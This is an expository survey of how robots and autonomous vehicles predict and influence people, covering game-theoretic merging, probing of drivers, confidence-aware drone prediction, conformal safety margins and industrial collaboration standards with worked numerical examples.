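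*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) starts from the full game, in which neither player knows the other's reward. Sadigh decides against solving it for the same reasons as Dragan, such as the amount of computation. Her planner instead makes the car the leader. It assumes that the driver knows what the car will do over the next few moments, treats it as fixed, and chooses their own best response. The modeled driver never tries to change the car's plan, for example by speeding up to discourage it from merging.

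The plan is the solution to one optimisation inside another:

driver's response to u_R: u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

car's plan: the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Here x is the current position and speed of both cars, u_R is the autonomous car's steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and u_H is the human driver's. R_R and R_H are their total rewards over that time. The autonomous car controls only u_R, but it can choose u_R to bring about a particular response from the driver.

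Solving the driver's problem afresh for every plan the car might try would be too slow. Sadigh's planner therefore starts with one plan and improves it step by step, using L-BFGS, a standard method that follows the slope of the reward. To find the slope, it has to know how the driver's best response would shift if the car's plan changed slightly. At her best response, a small change in her own action no longer improves her reward, so the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero. It must still be zero after the car's plan changes, which gives

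du_H*/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

Suppose the car edges r metres into Ana's lane and she slows by h metres per second. Let her reward be −h² − (4r − h)², so she dislikes both slowing down and slowing by less than the car's position requires. The second derivative with respect to h is −4, and the mixed derivative is 8. The formula gives −8/−4 = 2, so Ana slows by another 2 metres per second for each further metre the car edges over. The planner computes this number without searching through her options again. Like the planner for legible reaching, it may miss a better plan. The car carries out the first step of its plan and then plans again.

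Sadigh inferred the driver's reward from recordings of one person driving in a simulator among autonomous cars that followed fixed routes. She used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that best explains someone's behaviour. The reward was a weighted sum of five features: staying on the road, keeping to the middle of a lane, speed, heading along the road, and distance from other cars. The distance feature covers an area stretched along the other car's direction of travel, so being directly in front of or behind a car counts as more dangerous than being the same distance to one side.

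### Manoeuvres that nobody programmed

Sadigh's planner contains no rules for signalling or taking turns. She gave the car a reward for some effect on the driver, such as a lower speed, and the planner computed actions to produce it. The car merged in front of the driver to slow her down. It straddled two lanes, leaving only the third free, to make her change lanes. It backed up slightly at an intersection to get her to cross first.

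In the model, the driver holds back to avoid a collision. If the car backs up, driving on becomes safer for her and is then her best response. People would probably read backing up as a polite gesture, but the planner doesn't represent gestures. Even a car rewarded only for reaching its destination quickly, and not for influencing anyone, may merge ahead of a driver because it predicts that she will brake.

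Ten licensed drivers tested these plans in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They drove with a car that was rewarded for influencing them in a specific way and with one that was not. They drove significantly slower when the car was rewarded for slowing them down (p < .0001). In the lane-change test, they moved further in the direction the car was rewarded for, both left (p < .0001) and right (p < .001). Significantly more of them crossed the intersection first when the car was rewarded for getting them to do so (p < .0001). Participants slowed down less than predicted by the model, which was based on only one driver.

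These results show that the car can cause a particular reaction, but they don't show that traffic flows better. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report that a car planning in this way is more efficient than one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of the same research, describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. Tests with ten people in a simple simulator are not enough to support the claim about safety, especially as each person met only one autonomous car at a time and could not be hurt.

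### Nudging in to see who is paying attention

No single model fits every driver, because some brake for a merging car, others never do, and someone who usually brakes may be looking at a phone. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, therefore treat the driver's state as hidden and have the car act in ways that help reveal it. Similarly, the kitchen robot fetched shared ingredients so that the cook's next step would reveal the dish.

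The car keeps a probability for each type of driver and updates it by Bayes' rule, using a noisily rational model with a separate reward for each type. It also gets credit for reducing its own uncertainty:

car's total reward = reward for driving well + λ × (uncertainty now − uncertainty after the driver's response)

Entropy measures the car's uncertainty about the driver's type. It is 0 when the car is sure and 1 bit when two types are equally likely. Suppose 90% of drivers are attentive and the rest are distracted. If the car edges towards their lane, an attentive driver slows down with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. Seeing the driver's response reduces the entropy from 0.47 bits to 0.31 bits on average. If the car stays in its lane, both types drive on as before, so it learns nothing. The weight λ determines how much inconvenience or risk the car accepts to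 learn the driver's type.

In simulation, the car found three ways to test a driver: edging into the next lane, braking slightly in front of her, and inching into an intersection. In a related simulation, it slowed down and moved aside to open a space and test whether the driver meant to merge into its lane. She completed the merge sooner, although the car had no reward for helping her.

Eight people drove in the simulator, sometimes paying attention to the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car estimated their state more accurately when it probed them than when it only watched (p < .0001). Averaged over both methods, its estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. Without probing, it sometimes mistook one state for the other. The car also behaved more carefully once it estimated that someone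 was distracted, moving back into its own lane, braking less sharply, or backing up to make space.

The researchers created the distracted driver by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions in their ordinary model, and participants were distracted in only one way. A car on the road would meet drivers who are tired, lost or angry, and some of them might react to a nudge as an attentive driver would. Sadigh and colleagues also point out that people may dislike being probed, and that probing may make a defensive driver more aggressive. In some of their tests, the car came dangerously close to the other vehicle or collided with it because its ordinary reward for safety was too weak. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, address the problem of probing several people at once.

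### How sure the car has to be

In the table above, merging ahead gains 1 if Ana yields and costs 50 if she doesn't, while waiting is worth 0. If p is the probability that she fails to yield, merging is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − 50p = 1 − 51p

This is positive only if p is below 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose the car estimates p at 1% when it is actually 3%. The car expects to gain 0.49 from each merge but loses 0.53 on average. The two values of p differ by only two percentage points, and in both cases the driver nearly always yields.

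The prediction therefore has to be well calibrated, meaning that when the car gives drivers a 1% chance of not yielding, about 1% of them don't yield. Checking this takes a lot of data. If the true rate were 2%, there would still be about a 5% chance that every driver yields in 149 merges in a row. A test with ten drivers can show that people usually brake, but not whether 1% or 3% of them fail to yield. The 2016 planner doesn't estimate p, because it plans around a single best response. Sadigh calls probabilistic prediction of the driver's actions an important next step.

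A nudge can bring p below the limit. Suppose an attentive driver fails to yield 1% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time, and the other numbers are the same as before.

| What the car has seen | Probability that the driver is attentive | Probability of not yielding | Value of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.90 | 2.9% | −0.48 |
| Driver slowed after the nudge | 0.98 | 1.5% | 0.26 |
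| Driver carried on after the nudge | 0.53 | 9.9% | −4.1 |

Without the nudge, the car should wait. With it, the car can merge if the driver slows, which happens 83% of the time, and wait otherwise. This makes the nudge worth about 0.21 on average, but the benefit disappears if the nudge has more than about a 0.4% chance of causing a collision. The drivers the car most needs to identify are also the least likely to notice the nudge.

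### Drivers with plans of their own

Ana may not accept that the car is the leader. If she speeds up as it edges over, she is trying to commit first, and a planner that expects her to yield will misread this until the gap has almost closed. Sadigh acknowledges that her model would not work well against an adversary, but expects it to be good enough for everyday driving. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) mentions a later planner that infers whether the human is playing first or second. With this planner, the car could take Ana's acceleration as evidence that she is leading, and drop back.

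Other planners treat the car and the human driver as acting at the same time and look for a Nash equilibrium. Some also estimate how much weight each driver gives to other people's interests compared with their own. This represents bargaining and concessions better than a model in which drivers only react. But in the merging game, such a planner still has to choose between the two equilibria. These planners also need the driver's reward, either given or learned beforehand. If Ana cares less about a dented bumper than the model assumes, solving the game more exactly doesn't correct the mistake.

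A planner can also predict drivers correctly and still treat them badly. A car that knows people will brake has a reason to cut in whenever it gains a little time. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that cars are becoming more aggressive as their planners make more use of game theory, and proposes adding courtesy to what the car optimises. In simplified form:

car's total reward = its own reward − c × what its behaviour costs the other driver

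Suppose the car can squeeze in close to Ana, which raises its reward by 1 and reduces hers by 0.6, or merge with more space, which raises its reward by 0.8 and reduces hers by 0.2. With c = 0 it squeezes in, and with c above 0.5 it leaves her more space. The paper reports that courtesy helps to explain how people drive in NGSIM, a dataset of real traffic, so a planner that leaves it out may also predict human drivers less well. The term doesn't protect Ana from a car that misjudges what bothers her, because the car computes her loss from its own model of her reward. Somebody also has to choose c, and a taxi company and the drivers around its cars may prefer different values.

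### Influence that wears off

All these models assume that a driver responds to the same manoeuvre the same way each time. To test this, Sagheb and colleagues had people meet a leader-follower car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Ten participants drove in a simulator, while 45 others watched the start of each encounter online and then chose to yield or pass. Participants scored points for making progress, and the car was rewarded for slowing them down.

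The car lost much of its influence over repeated encounters. Online participants passed it significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first (p < .001), except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded at first. Those in the simulator got significantly further along the road by the end in all three settings. They had practised without the car until they reached expert-level scores, so they had probably learned how the car behaved, not just how to use the controls. The people who refused to turn the table HERB's way, and refused again in the hallway, had similarly learned about the robot's behaviour when it gave in.

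Sagheb and colleagues' first remedy was to make the robot harder to predict. They tried adding random noise to its actions, rewarding it for varying its path, and rewarding it for keeping people uncertain about whether it would avoid a collision. The third method worked best with simulated drivers. They then tested this method with a drone that repeatedly crossed the path of 11 people carrying blocks across a room. The standard drone always gave way when a person came within a fixed distance. The unpredictable one sometimes gave way earlier and sometimes later, and it spent significantly less time backing off over 25 crossings (p < .001). This is only weak evidence that unpredictability prevents influence from fading, because the standard drone's loss of influence over the session was not statistically significant (p = .09).

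Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, went further and modelled how people adapt. In this model, a driver has a current strategy, such as driving defensively, and a rule for how the car's behaviour changes that strategy. The car cannot observe either, so it estimates both during the interaction. It can then consider that cutting in now may make the driver more aggressive at the next encounter.

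Twenty people drove with this car, with the standard leader-follower car and with a version that added noise, 30 times each on a highway and at an intersection. All three cars influenced people at first, but only the car with the model of adaptation still influenced them at the end. People made significantly less progress with it than with either of the others (p < .001). It also had fewer collisions at the intersection, though on the highway it had about as many as the noisy version. Participants found it the hardest of the three to predict and felt they had to change their driving more.

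This is the opposite of legible motion, and it is a poor model for public roads. A driver who can't tell whether a car will avoid a collision may brake hard or swerve with other cars behind her. The car in these studies also worked against the participants, since its reward rose as they slowed down, so they had every reason to find a way around it. Although none of these experiments tested it, backing up so that someone else can go first might keep working for much longer, because the driver gains by responding as the car predicts.

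A real driver seldom meets the same car 30 times in a row, but if hundreds of taxis in a city run the same software, drivers can learn a trick from one and use it on the rest. If people discover that driverless cars always back down, Ana's best response is always to keep going, and a car that still assumes she will yield is using an outdated model.

### Driverless taxis among other drivers

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, offers the largest real-world test in the United States. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), its cars were operating in 15 US cities by August 2026 and kept encountering situations for which they had no preset response.

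An incident on 6 November 2026 resembled the manoeuvres in Sadigh's simulator. As Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris. A Waymo approached the stopped cars, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the Waymo settled back into its lane. A leader-follower model would mispredict the officers if it gave them the reward of ordinary drivers, who want to make progress and avoid a collision, because the officers' job was to block traffic. The video doesn't show whether Waymo's software predicted that they would yield, was testing their reaction, or had only found what looked like a free path.

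California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways that month after a string of incidents, including this one. The company then stopped using interstates nationwide, as Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, and on 20 November it recalled its cars for a software update. The recall concerned closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. The cars now drive mainly on local roads and minor state highways, so for now they provide little new evidence about merging at high speed.

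Excessive caution also affects other drivers. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move’* describes a woman who was stuck behind two Waymos at an intersection for 50 minutes and finally called the police. She could not influence them by the usual means, such as honking or catching the driver's eye.

These reports describe conspicuous failures. They don't show how Waymo's software predicts what other drivers will do or how much it relies on them giving way. They also don't give the rate at which drivers brake sharply when a Waymo merges, or the rate when a person does. Comparing these rates on the same roads over several months would show how much the cars impose on other drivers and whether people are learning to ignore them.

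## Flying near a pedestrian whom the robot's model does not fit

The officers who closed the gap in front of the Waymo had a goal that a model of ordinary drivers leaves out. Every model of people leaves something out, so a robot needs a way to detect when its predictions are failing. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, using a small drone that crosses a room where a person is walking. The drone's model includes her destination and predicts that she will take the direct route, but she walks around spilled coffee that the model doesn't include.

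The room is 3.66 metres square. The drone flies at up to 0.25 metres per second and the person walks at about 1 metre per second, so the drone can't get out of her way at the last moment.

### Confident in the wrong goal

The joystick robot's list of goals left out the napkin, but the robot could still become confident that the person wanted another object, because goal inference only compares the listed goals with one another. Suppose a list contains only a desk and a window, but the person is walking to a coat stand. Her latest step has a probability of 0.02 if she wants the desk and 0.001 if she wants the window. If both goals were equally likely before the step, Bayes' rule gives the desk a probability of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001), or about 0.95, even though the step fits neither goal well.

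The spill causes a similar mistake even though the drone has the pedestrian's goal right. The drone's cost function for her counts only the distance walked, so it can't account for a detour. If β is high, the drone keeps predicting that she will head straight for her goal from her current position, and it may plan to fly through the space she is about to enter.

The joystick system of Zurek and colleagues gave control back to the user when none of its listed goals explained the user's commands. A drone flying near a pedestrian has no user to take over, so it has to keep flying and needs a prediction that reflects how uncertain the pedestrian's motion is.

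### Treating β as unknown

In the noisily rational model, β usually describes how consistently a person chooses cheap actions. Fisac and colleagues reinterpret it as the robot's confidence in its model, because someone avoiding an unseen spill can look as erratic to the robot as someone wandering at random. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every movement:

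P(β | movements so far) ∝ P(latest movement | β) × P(β | earlier movements)

The robot predicts the person's path for each value of β and averages the predictions, giving more weight to more probable values. Between updates, it moves the probabilities slightly closer together, so old observations gradually lose influence.

Suppose β can take only two values. At the higher value, the person steps towards her goal with probability 0.75 and away from it with probability 0.25. At β = 0, she walks at random, so each step has probability 0.5. The robot starts with a confidence of 0.5 in the higher value, and she then alternates between a step towards the goal and a step away. Each pair of steps has probability 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 under the higher value and 0.25 under random walking. Four pairs multiply the odds in favour of the higher value by (0.1875 / 0.25)⁴, or about 0.32, which reduces the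 robot's confidence to 0.24.

The last column of this table shows the probability the robot then assigns to her taking four steps in a row away from her goal. This probability does not account for the gradual forgetting.

| What the robot has seen | Confidence in the model | Chance of four steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 3.3% |
| One step towards, one away | 0.43 | 3.7% |
| Four such pairs | 0.24 | 4.8% |
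| Eight steps towards | 0.96 | 0.6% |

If the drone accepts a collision risk of at most 1%, the last case is the only one in which it can fly through the place where those four steps would take her.

The robot's confidence can also fall much faster. Suppose someone walking at random would take the step towards the coat stand with probability 0.125. If the robot estimates the goal and β together, that one step reduces its confidence in the model from 0.5 to 0.08, although the desk remains far more likely than the window. The robot still doesn't know about the coat stand, but it no longer relies on her going to the desk.

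### Keeping the risk below 1%

Wind and inertia push a drone off its planned path. Before the flight, a method called FaSTrack computes a box around the planned position that the drone will stay inside even under the worst disturbances its designers allow for. The drone must avoid a square around the person with sides of 0.3 metres, which the planner enlarges by the size of this box. For each future moment, the planner adds up the predicted probabilities of all the positions where the person would be close enough for a collision. If the prediction is right, this sum is an upper limit on the risk at that moment. The planner rejects any drone position where the sum exceeds 1%.

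The planner judges the whole path by only the highest of these single-moment risks. Ten moments with a risk of 0.9% each would pass, even though the risk over the whole flight could be as high as 9%. The overall risk is usually lower, because a person who is in the way at one moment is probably still in the way at the next. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic, and rely on the drone to replan as new predictions arrive. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the later journal version, claims that the paths are collision-free with high probability "to a good approximation".

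### Recorded walks and real drones

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive drone with two that kept β fixed. One kept it at 10 and so always relied on its model, while the other kept it at 0.05 and so hardly relied on its model.

When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew, all three drones did about equally well. When people walked around the spill, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the other two, which both came closer to people. In the third set-up, people walked to two known goals and then to one the drone didn't know. All three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

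Oddly, the drone with little trust in its model came closer to people than the adaptive one did, possibly because a very uncertain prediction spreads the probability thinly. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, a given square with sides of 0.3 metres would contain her only 0.7% of the time. That is below the 1% limit, so without the extra margin for wind and inertia, the planner would accept every route. A wider prediction therefore doesn't always make a drone more careful, and the limit has to suit the size of the room.

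The researchers also flew a real Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized drone, around a walking person. In *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018) extended the demonstration to two drones and two people. The drones predicted each person's path two seconds ahead, using a model that left out how the people might react to each other. When the people had to walk around one another, they left the predicted paths. The model's confidence fell, so its predictions widened and one drone waited until a person had passed. The low confidence thus made up for the missing interaction. In a simulation with five robots and ten pedestrians in a 25-by-20-metre area, all the robots reached their goals within 98 seconds. Predicting one person's path took about 0.15 seconds, which is slow for a fast robot.

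In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) reduced this to 0.008 seconds by simulating 8,192 possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor. They tested the method on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. With five people walking about, the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second, and it reached 1.1 with a different planner.

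At first the predictions filled most of the free space and made the robot too cautious, so Lu and colleagues programmed it not to predict sudden fast movement from anyone standing still, and used a looser risk limit of 10%. They saw some near-misses, which they attributed to errors in tracking people and to mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. β can fall only after someone has moved unexpectedly, which may be too late if that person is already close.

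### Planning for anything a person could do

A robot can avoid guessing the person's goal by using reachability analysis. Her forward reachable set contains every place she could physically reach in a given time. If she can walk at 1 metre per second in any direction, the set is a disc whose radius grows by 1 metre every second. If she starts in the middle of the drone's room, the disc covers 23% of the floor after one second, 88% after two, and all of it before three. A drone that has to stay outside the disc soon has nowhere to go, like the robots that froze in crowds.

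Planners usually deal with this by looking only a short time ahead and recomputing the set often. But safety then depends on how well and how often the planner can react, as *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020) points out. The drone in the example moves only 25 centimetres in a second, so a plan that is safe for one second may leave it unable to avoid the pedestrian in the next.

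In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) propose a compromise in which the robot ignores movements that are very unlikely under its model and treats all the rest as equally possible. In one example, the robot expects a person to walk to one of two goals, but she walks straight between them. The resulting prediction is much smaller than the full reachable set, and it depends less on the robot's initial estimate of her goal. The designer has to choose the probability below which the robot ignores a movement, and the robot has no protection against the movements it ignores. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a version that allows for a wider range of movements when confidence in the model is low.

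### Safety margins from past errors

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin from a predictor's past errors. Suppose a researcher records 99 walks, runs the predictor on each, and sorts the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 metres, the robot stays at least 0.4 metres further from the predicted position than it otherwise would. If the next walk comes from the same source as the first 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is within 0.4 metres.

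This works with any predictor, because a bad one simply gets a larger margin. In general, for K recorded walks and an acceptable miss rate ε, the margin is the error ranked

⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 walks, and with exactly 99 the margin is the largest error of all. The 48 walks in the drone study would be too few.

The guarantee holds on average over many walks, not for each situation separately. If one walk in 20 involves a spill, the robot could be wrong at every spill and still be right 90% of the time overall. If the recordings contain no spills, walks around a spill don't come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Confidence-aware prediction can respond to a person walking around a spill during the encounter, but it has no comparable guarantee when its model is wrong.

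### When people react to the robot

The drone's model assumes that the person doesn't react to the drone. Fisac and colleagues argue that this is cautious, since people who do react will tend to avoid a collision. But people in hallways sometimes dodge into each other's way. And if the drone makes someone swerve, it can't attribute the swerve to itself and only becomes less confident in its model. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) therefore have the robot estimate how the person and the robot influence each other, as well as how rational the person is.

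Conformal prediction has a related weakness. It computes its margin from how people behaved around one version of the robot, but adding the margin changes how the robot moves, and people may then respond differently. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, address this by simulating how people would react to the robot's current plan, computing the margin from those simulations, and planning again. With ten simulated people and a coverage target of 75%, these margins covered 93% of people's paths over the next 1.25 seconds, compared with 85% for margins from simulations without a robot.

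Better coverage did not make the robot more successful. It reached its goal without a collision in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 99 for the robot with fixed margins. The formal limit on the risk of hitting anyone is uninformative here because it adds a 5% risk for each of ten people at each of five time steps, for a total of 250%. The same program controlled the people in both the robot's simulations and the tests, so the robot's model of their reactions was unusually accurate.

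Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured how inaccurate a margin can become when others react. They simulated vehicles that avoided one another and compared a margin computed once with margins recomputed after each change in behaviour. A miss means a vehicle was outside the predicted region, and a success means the robot reached its goal in time without a collision.

| Method | Misses, two vehicles (target 15%) | Successes | Misses, three vehicles (target 10%) | Successes |
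|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin computed once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Margin recomputed | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Margin recomputed and predictor retrained | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The margin computed once was so large with two vehicles that they sometimes blocked each other, but it was far too small with three. A designer therefore can't account for people's reactions just by making the margin a little larger.

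Binny and Dixit prove that the margin settles if a change in it always leads to a smaller change in the next one. Suppose a margin of q metres makes others behave in a way that requires a margin of 0.3 + 0.5q. Starting from zero, the next margins are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.53, and they approach 0.60. If the factor were 1.2 instead of 0.5, the margins would keep growing. Nobody knows the factor for real pedestrians in advance. Even in the simulation with three vehicles, the margins began to change again when the researchers continued past four rounds without retraining the predictor.

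A robot can also adjust its margin while it moves. *CoCoNav* (2026) describes a system that does this in crowds, where prediction errors change with the surroundings. Adjusting the margin this way needs no advance model of how people will react, but it needs time to collect errors. Huang and colleagues point out that an earlier method of this kind, adaptive conformal prediction, guarantees its success rate only as an average over a very long run. A robot could achieve that average by being too cautious in empty corridors and not cautious enough near people.

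## Predicting a worker's movements in a shared factory cell

The drone's planner accepted a collision risk of up to 1% at any one moment, which may be tolerable for a palm-sized drone in a laboratory. A factory needs a much stronger guarantee, because an industrial arm can break bones and a worker may stand beside it all day. Speed limits, force limits and protective stops provide that guarantee whatever the worker intends. Models of the worker instead help the arm keep out of the worker's way at a shared bench, so that both can work at once and the arm seldom has to stop.

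### Planning around the next reach

Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people do a shared task with two versions of a robot. The baseline version took the shortest path to its target. The adaptive version used human-aware motion planning, which considers the person's next task when choosing a path. For example, if a worker is about to reach for a screw on the left of the bench and the arm's shortest path crosses that side, a human-aware planner sends the arm round the right before the worker has started to move.

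| Measure | Adaptive robot compared with baseline |
|---|---|
| Speed of completing the task | 5.57% faster |
| Time in which both moved at once | 19.9% more |
| Human idle time | 2.96% less |
| Robot idle time | 17.3% less |
| Distance between person and robot | 15.1% greater |

With the adaptive robot, the two partners moved at the same time more often and still kept further apart, even though taking turns is the easiest way to keep a distance. The robot benefited much more than the person, whose idle time hardly changed. In questionnaires, participants also said they felt safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot and were more satisfied with it as a teammate.

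The baseline robot ignored the person, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of anticipating the worker's next reach from the benefit of just avoiding the arm's current position. The next task is also easier to predict in assembly work with a fixed order than it was in the kitchen, where a tomato could be used in dozens of dishes.

### Learning where a worker's arm goes

A planner can also learn from watching the worker. In *Considering Avoidance and Consistency in Motion Planning for Human-Robot Manipulation*, Hayne, Luo and Berenson noticed that two people who reach repeatedly into the same space soon form separate "lanes". For example, one may keep an elbow low while the other reaches over the top. Their planner finds the worker's lanes and keeps the robot's arm out of them.

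It divides the space above the bench into small cubes and counts the time steps in which the worker's body occupies each one. The cost of moving the robot's arm through a cube is

cost = log(count + 1) / log(highest count + 1) × depth

The depth term falls from 1 at the innermost point of a lane to 0 at the point furthest outside it, so the planner can use it to find the direction out. The logarithm keeps quick reaches from counting for almost nothing. Suppose a worker's resting hand occupies one cube for 999 time steps and a fast reach passes through another for 9. A simple fraction would give the second cube less than 1% of the first one's value, and the arm would hardly avoid it. With logarithms, the second cube gets a third of the first one's value (log 10 / log 1000).

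A second cost favours paths through the cubes that the robot's arm has used before for the same task. Hayne and colleagues had seen people move cautiously around an unfamiliar robot and become bolder as it repeated its movements, so they wanted the arm to move consistently. This aim can conflict with keeping the arm out of the worker's way. In simulation, adding the second cost moved the arm somewhat further into the worker's lanes, though usually less far than a straight path would have.

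In a study with people, participants succeeded at their own task more often with either the avoiding planner or the combined one than with a baseline arm, and the work was no slower. The combined planner did best. The baseline arm repeated the same path every time, but consistency alone was not enough to match the other two planners when that path ran through the worker's lane.

The lanes record only where the worker has been, so the planner has no information about the worker's goal or current task and can't anticipate their first reach to a new place. Hayne and colleagues describe earlier systems that predict individual reaches. One used a library of recorded reaches to build Gaussian mixture models, which represent each kind of reach as a typical path with some spread around it. It compared the beginning of a new reach with these models and predicted the space the arm would sweep through,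 so it inferred goals using recorded movements instead of a cost function. Another system learned a cost function from recordings of two people working together, much as Sadigh inferred a driver's reward.

These systems learned from people who were working alone or with another person, and a worker beside a robot may reach differently. Hayne and colleagues therefore recorded people while they worked with the robot. *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* (Dinh, Oguz and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that uses data to predict a person's movement and aims to avoid the person in a way the person can predict. The robot starts from a movement template, adds a penalty for approaching obstacles such as a human arm, and improves the result against a cost function.

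### Rules for working without a fence

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its second part (ISO, 2025) incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots sharing a workspace. The new text drops the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application, including the arm, tool, workpiece and task, can be collaborative. For example, an arm too weak to bruise anyone can still cut a person if it is holding a knife.

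IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, lists the standard's three types of collaboration. In hand-guided control, the worker leads the arm by hand. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the arm far enough away that it can stop before anyone touches it. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the arm can hit or squeeze. None of them requires the robot to model the worker's goals.

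For a brief knock, ISO/TS 15066 relates speed to force with a simple model, in which the energy of the collision goes into compressing the body like a spring:

½μv² = F² / 2k, so v = F / √(μk)

Here v is the speed of the collision, F is the highest force allowed, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is the effective mass of the arm and the body part together, found from 1/μ = 1/(arm's mass) + 1/(body part's mass). Suppose the arm's moving mass is 10 kg and F is 280 newtons. For a hand with a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the arm may move at up to 1.36 metres per second. For a chest with a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the limit is only 0.63 metres per second, because the chest recoils less easily. A hand trapped against the bench can't recoil, so the designer has to consider clamping separately.

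The designer also has to show that the safety functions will work. Engineers grade them from performance level a to e by how rarely they fail dangerously. Level d means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* explains that the old standard often required level d for all functions, while the new one sets the level for each function according to its risk. According to IBF Solutions, very weak robots usually need only level b.

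### How far away the arm has to stop

Speed and separation monitoring depends on a calculation that ISO/TS 15066 set out as a sum. The revised standard covers the separation distance in an annex that is binding on anyone who claims to follow it, whereas its annex of contact limits is only guidance. In simplified form, the sum is

required distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowances

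The allowances cover how far a hand can reach into a sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it normally assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. With allowances of 0.2 metres, the required distance is 1.09 metres. The table also shows two ways to reduce this distance. In the middle column, the arm moves at half the speed and brakes just as hard. In the last column, the robot predicts that the person will move at only 0.5 metres per second.

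| Distance in metres | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s | Arm at 1 m/s, slower person predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approaches while the arm reacts and stops | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Arm moves before it brakes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Arm moves while braking | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Allowances | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Required distance** | **1.09** | **0.69** | **0.65** |

The two reductions are almost the same size, but only the first is safe for anyone who moves at up to 1.6 metres per second, because it depends on the robot's own speed, which the robot controls and can check. If the robot relies on the prediction and the person lunges towards it at 1.6 metres per second, they together cover 0.89 metres before the arm stops. They started 0.65 metres apart, so they collide even if every sensor is perfectly accurate.

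### What a prediction is allowed to change

A distance of 1.09 metres is awkward at a bench, where a worker may be closer than that for most of the shift. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) points out that planners which change only the robot's speed cope well with brief, rare intrusions, but keep stopping the robot when people often work close to it. The alternative is to change the path as well, and to consider in advance how much time a path will lose to slowdowns and stops.

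Suppose the arm's direct path takes 2 seconds, but the worker's next reach has a 60% chance of triggering a 3-second stop. A detour takes 2.6 seconds and has a 10% chance of the same stop. The direct path then takes 3.8 seconds on average and the detour 2.9, so the arm should take the detour. If the prediction is wrong and the worker reaches the other way, the arm loses a few seconds, but the worker is still protected because a separate safety monitor measures the actual distance and stops the arm.

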